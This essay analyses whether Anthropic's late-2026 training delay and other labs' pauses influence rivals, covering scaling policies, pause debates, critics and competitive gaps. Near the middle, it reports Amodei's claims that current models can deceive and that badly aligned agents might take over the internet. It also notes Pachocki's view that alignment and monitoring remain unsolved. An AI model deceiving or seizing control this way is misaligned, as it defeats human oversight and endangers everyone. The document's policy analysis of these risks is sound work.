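OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra by early September, about three weeks after Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the model had been delayed. In the days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

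OpenAI's rivals seem to have responded more to the accident than to the pause. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face attack began a wider change in how the laboratories thought about scaling safely. Amodei wrote in September that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. These responses support the idea that evidence of danger can persuade a rival more easily than restraint alone. But OpenAI paused after a serious security failure that required urgent repairs, so its pause is weak evidence about whether a leader would stop without such a failure.

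### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's announcement of November 30, 2026, is the clearest case so far of a leading company delaying development without first having an accident of its own. It moved pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its systems for detecting misuse improve, which delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

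The release pause affects customers, while the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successors slow development. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei describes it as a small first step toward a speed limit on AI improving AI (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Six weeks of delay in pretraining does not mean six weeks of delay in capability, because other research continues. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates the following effects:

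| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI research accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the project's model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. If they are roughly right and Anthropic keeps the 14-day experiment, that experiment matters more than the six-week delay, which attracted most of the attention.

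The mathematician Olle Häggström considers even this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI needs six more generations of Claude to reach the level that matters. A wait for each generation would then add at most 84 days in total.

The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reported. At that pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in 12 weeks the year before. The six-week delay therefore sets the company back further than it once would have, but safety researchers also have more new capability to deal with each month.

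| Case | What the company delayed | What continued | A rival's later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | Full release, by almost 9 months | Work on larger models | Two graduates released a copy after 6 months |
| Google's LaMDA, May 2021 | Public release | Research and training | OpenAI released ChatGPT after 18 months |
| First Claude, spring 2022 | Public release, by about a year | Safety research and training | OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year |
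| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release | Work on later models | OpenAI found similar danger in Astra after 4 months |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Some training, by 2 weeks or more | Smaller training runs and tests | Anthropic committed to outside evaluators in September |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining, by at least 6 weeks, and some releases | Other research | Too early to say |

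The moves in the last column came after the delays, but not necessarily because of them.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic once promised to pause AI development regardless of what its rivals did. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy required a pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

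Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most on AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One test for this is whether AI has doubled the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two did before. If effective scale, the policy's measure of model strength, normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the rate.

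At that point, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should be able to make a strong case that even the most capable governments could not steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this industry-wide standard unilaterally, and it promises less: ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, and public risk reports with outside review. This is now a practical matter because, as Constantin notes, Anthropic announced in the autumn that it had reached its threshold for AI speeding up research.

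Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a significant lead or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards. Its closest rivals are too near for the first condition to have required the November delay, and nobody has shown that the second condition holds, so the delay was probably voluntary. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may pause whenever it thinks doing so is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it.

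OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more dangerous, but OpenAI may relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions for doing so: OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

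These conditions limit a race to the bottom but do not rule it out. Suppose a careless company releases a dangerous system and OpenAI then relaxes some of its safeguards. Anthropic could no longer argue that all its competitors had contained the risk, so its promise to match them would not apply. If all its competitors had strong safeguards, the promise would hold Anthropic to their standard. The two policies could therefore help sustain either mutual restraint or mutual carelessness, much as two firms may both pace or both race in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

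OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. After the Hugging Face attack, the company said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

### Arguments over whether one company should stop

In June 2026, Anthropic argued for a way to slow down or pause all frontier AI development but did not propose to stop alone. In its statement, co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro conceded that one laboratory could pause immediately, but said this would accomplish "much less" than a joint pause because it would mainly change which laboratory led. The passage is reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Should AI companies pause frontier AI development* (2026).

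Quartz reported that a credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. It also warned that treaties such as the one on intermediate-range missiles took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* lists this problem first among the obstacles. The nuclear cuts of 1991 took only days, but neither side could verify them.

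Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is incomplete, because a change of leader makes the world less safe only if the new leader is more dangerous, and a short pause might not change the leader. The argument is stronger against a long or open-ended pause than against a delay of a few weeks, which may be why Anthropic could make it in June and still delay its own training in November.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped with the wording.

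The statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. The statement is good evidence that many people inside these companies want a joint slowdown. But it can't show that a lone slowdown would fail, and it gives each company a reason to wait for someone else.

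Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act or deceive well enough to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, Amodei wrote, so even an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. Amodei also warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over the entire internet.

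The essay separates steps one company can take alone from those that require others. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Limiting the pace of progress would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government help because of legal obstacles, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. This order fits the theory that monitoring has to come before mutual restraint.

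By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators, and a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei added the training delay and proposed a law that would make all frontier companies assess risks, accept testing and wait before using new models in AI research. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

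The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. Lifland argues that this would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries could then negotiate a joint slowdown. If talks failed and China were determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. The group has also argued for slowing down late, when the danger is greatest, but it sees diplomacy as a reason to stop early.

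This plan resembles Schelling's idea of restraint that lasts only if the other side reciprocates. Its weakness is that nobody knows how China would respond. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause", but Axios quotes no evidence for this. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which shows some willingness to cooperate, though much less than a pause would require. A six-week delay by one company would also be a far weaker signal than a national halt.

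### Critics who see self-interest

Some critics think companies call for restraint to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested that Anthropic was using safety concerns to shield its business from models that anyone can download. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied this but acknowledged that a ban on such models would protect American companies from competition, Quartz (2026) reported. Amodei also said that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the largest companies and favor smaller ones, such as by exempting those with low revenue, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

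Anthropic's June statement also raised suspicion because the company had filed confidentially for a public share offering only days before. Scientific American noted that skeptics saw the company's warnings as a business strategy. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treats the statement as a more rational version of an old alarm, and points out that fears of mass unemployment have not come true either. That doesn't address Anthropic's main concern, losing control of AI that improves itself.

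A company that supports rules for everyone is easier to accuse of self-interest than one that delays alone, because rules can burden its rivals, whereas a delay mainly burdens the company itself. However, a delay that does the company little harm could still help it win support for rules that favor it, or improve its reputation. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, so investors evidently did not think that the day's news was bad for the company. Investors also learned other things that day, so the rise doesn't show how they judged the delay itself.

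OpenAI has faced similar criticism. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that the company had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders warned about the dangers, Axios reported.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different objection, which applies even if Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic says that showing careful companies can succeed encourages rivals to improve their safety. Mowshowitz replies that this also encourages them to go faster, which is a bad trade if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate. Amodei concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, though a less powerful one. If so, a leader that slows down would lose only some of its influence over rivals.

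### How close the rivals are

Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He has an interest in this estimate because a short lead makes a six-week delay look like a larger sacrifice, but independent measurements also show a close race.

First place can change quickly. In the autumn of 2026, Google held it for at most three weeks on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its Gemini 4 Carbon took the top position on October 28, although only selected users could try the model. On November 18, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked the new model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

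Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are also close behind. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public models from closed developers by about three months, and the best American one by about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that downloadable models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. If that gap holds, a company that restricts a model like Mythos gives defenders roughly half a year before anyone can download something similar.

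These measurements compare models that outsiders can test, but the laboratories also have stronger unreleased models. In the week after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The real gap between two laboratories could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models.

In computing power, the American advantage over China appears much larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. That comparison covers only two sites, but if the national gap is also large, the United States could slow down and later regain its lead more easily than one American company could regain a lead over another. In Gan's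 simulations, the better-equipped leader does regain its lead after slowing down.

Nobody has directly measured how long a rival would take to catch up. A rival's public lag in months could overstate that time if the rival has a stronger model that it has not yet released.

### Causes that the dates cannot separate

Anthropic's slowdown was five days old on December 5, 2026, and its pretraining will not begin until January at the earliest. Google's four releases came before the announcement, so they were not a response to it. Google DeepMind's statement crediting AI that helps improve itself for Gemini's recent progress also came before it, on November 29. Rivals' releases in the next few weeks will also be weak evidence of how they are responding, because companies plan and train models months in advance.

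Even later, researchers will not be able to tell from release dates alone how rivals responded. Companies delay models to fix security problems, because they lack computing power, or for legal or commercial reasons. Governments can change the dates too, as the Trump administration did when it restricted Fable 5. And a model released on schedule may have had more or less safety testing than its developer planned.

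Better evidence would come from inside the companies. Evaluators could record how much computing power each laboratory moves between capability and safety research, when it begins its largest training runs, and whether it changes those plans after a rival slows down. If OpenAI or Google adopted Anthropic's 14-day wait, that would be the most direct sign so far that one company's restraint had spread. But a company might also adopt the wait because it expects Congress, which is considering new rules for AI, to require one.
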